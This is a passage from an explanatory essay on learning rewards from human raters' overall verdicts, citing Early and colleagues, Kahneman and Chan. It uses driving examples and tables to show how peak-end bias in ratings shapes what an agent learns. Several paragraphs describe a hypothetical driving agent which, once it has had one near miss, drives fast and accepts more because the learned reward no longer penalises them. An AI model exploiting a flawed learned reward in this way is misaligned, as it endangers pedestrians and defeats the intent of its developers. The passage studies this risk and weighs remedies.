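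In one task, treasure had value only if the agent had already picked up a key, and the agent's position didn't reveal whether it had. A model without memory predicted the runs' scores with a mean squared error of 7.8, compared with 0.4 for Early and colleagues' main model, which had memory. That memory learned to separate runs with the key from runs without it, although the model was given no information about the key. All the scores came from scripts, so the study doesn't show whether the method can recover a human rater's habits.

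In principle, a model with memory can reproduce the peak-end rule exactly by making each step's reward equal the change in the verdict so far. Here is Drive 1 with a second, equally bad brush at step 7.

| Step | 1 | 2–4 | 5 (brush) | 6 | 7 (brush) | 8 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict so far | 1 | 1 | −4 | −1.5 | −4 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Reward | +1 | 0 each | −5 | +2.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 | 0 each |

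The second near miss lowers the reward by 2.5 points, and the calm step after it raises the reward by the same amount. After one near miss, an agent trained on this reward therefore gains nothing by avoiding another, provided it has time to recover before the end. The plain sum fits this rater less well, but it penalises every near miss as long as its fitted penalty is above zero. Predicting verdicts more accurately can therefore make an agent less safe if the agent is then trained to maximise the predicted verdicts.

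### Whether to serve the verdict or the moments

In a footnote, Early and colleagues ask whether an agent should maximise the reward with or without a rater's bias, once a program has learned that bias. They leave the answer to people with more relevant expertise, but argue that the program has to model the bias in either case. One of their examples is a holiday planner that learns from customers' star ratings. If customers follow the peak-end rule, the planner can get more stars by spending the budget on a few key moments.

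The case for correcting the verdict is that raters would reject parts of their own rule if they thought about it. Early and colleagues relate this to the difference between what people prefer and what they would like to prefer. Kahneman and colleagues, whose axioms support adding up the moments, think people would reject duration neglect in this way. Presumably, few people would say that three near misses are no worse than one.

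The case is stronger for driving than for holidays. A customer keeps the memory of a holiday, which is some reason to plan for a good memory. A pedestrian is in danger for every second that a car drives too close, whatever the rater remembers of the clip.

But people can reject one part of the peak-end rule without accepting that rewards should be added up. Even the people who learned to add up rewards in the delivery game only partly agreed with the adding rule. Someone who prefers the slow Drive 3 to the brisk Drive 1 may still prefer it after an hour's thought.

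One reason to defer to the verdict is that a whole run may have value that its steps lack. Early and colleagues mention gymnastics, where judges score a routine of several linked manoeuvres. Similarly, a driver who makes a mistake and then slows down and leaves more room has shown an ability to recover that can't be seen in any single step. A rater who ranks Drive 1 above Drive 2 may be responding to that ability rather than to a quirk of memory.

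Correcting an error is also hard without a trusted model of it, and verdicts alone can't provide one. As Early and colleagues point out, the mathematics is the same whether the hidden influence is in the rater's mind or in something the rater can see and the program can't. Suppose raters penalise danger more heavily at the end of trips because many trips end outside schools, which the program's data don't show. An engineer who removed this "end effect" would remove a good reason for caution. The model needn't be exact, though, since assuming the right type of bias was often enough in Chan and colleagues' simulations.

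Correcting the combining rule also doesn't help if the rater saw nothing alarming, as can happen with a lucky overtaking move.

When danger is brief, neither maximising the sum of a rater's moment scores nor maximising the same rater's peak-end verdict is always the more cautious policy. Suppose an agent following either policy faces one choice at the start of a ten-step drive and another after a brush with danger at step 2. In both cases, the fast drive ends on a good step.

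| Choice | Option | Sum of moment scores | Peak-end verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Drive slowly, no danger | 0 | 0 |
| At the start | Drive fast, one brush | 5 | −1.5 |
| After a brush at step 2 | Drive slowly from then on | −3 | −2 |
| After a brush at step 2 | Drive fast, two more brushes | −5 | −1.5 |

An agent that maximises the sum accepts the first near miss to go faster, but slows down when driving fast would lead to two more. An agent that maximises the verdict avoids the first near miss. Once one has happened, though, it drives fast and accepts two more, because further near misses no longer count against the verdict and a good ending improves it.

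Developers could combine the two by setting the penalty for danger from verdicts on drives with no more than one near miss, then applying it to every near miss. This keeps the rater's view that a near miss is serious. By the earlier calculation, the penalty for a near miss halfway through a ten-step drive would cancel the reward from 24 good steps, and the agent would drive slowly in both cases. The method corrects only the neglect of repeated danger, which is the tendency raters seem most likely to disown.

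Correcting the verdict still depends on the developers' judgement that a second near miss is as bad as the first, and the size of the penalty depends on the length of the drives. Developers could check both points with the raters by showing them a drive with one near miss and a drive with three, pointing out that they gave both the same grade, and asking whether they want to change it. This takes longer than an ordinary comparison, but a few such pairs per rater may be enough, and the raters would make any correction themselves.
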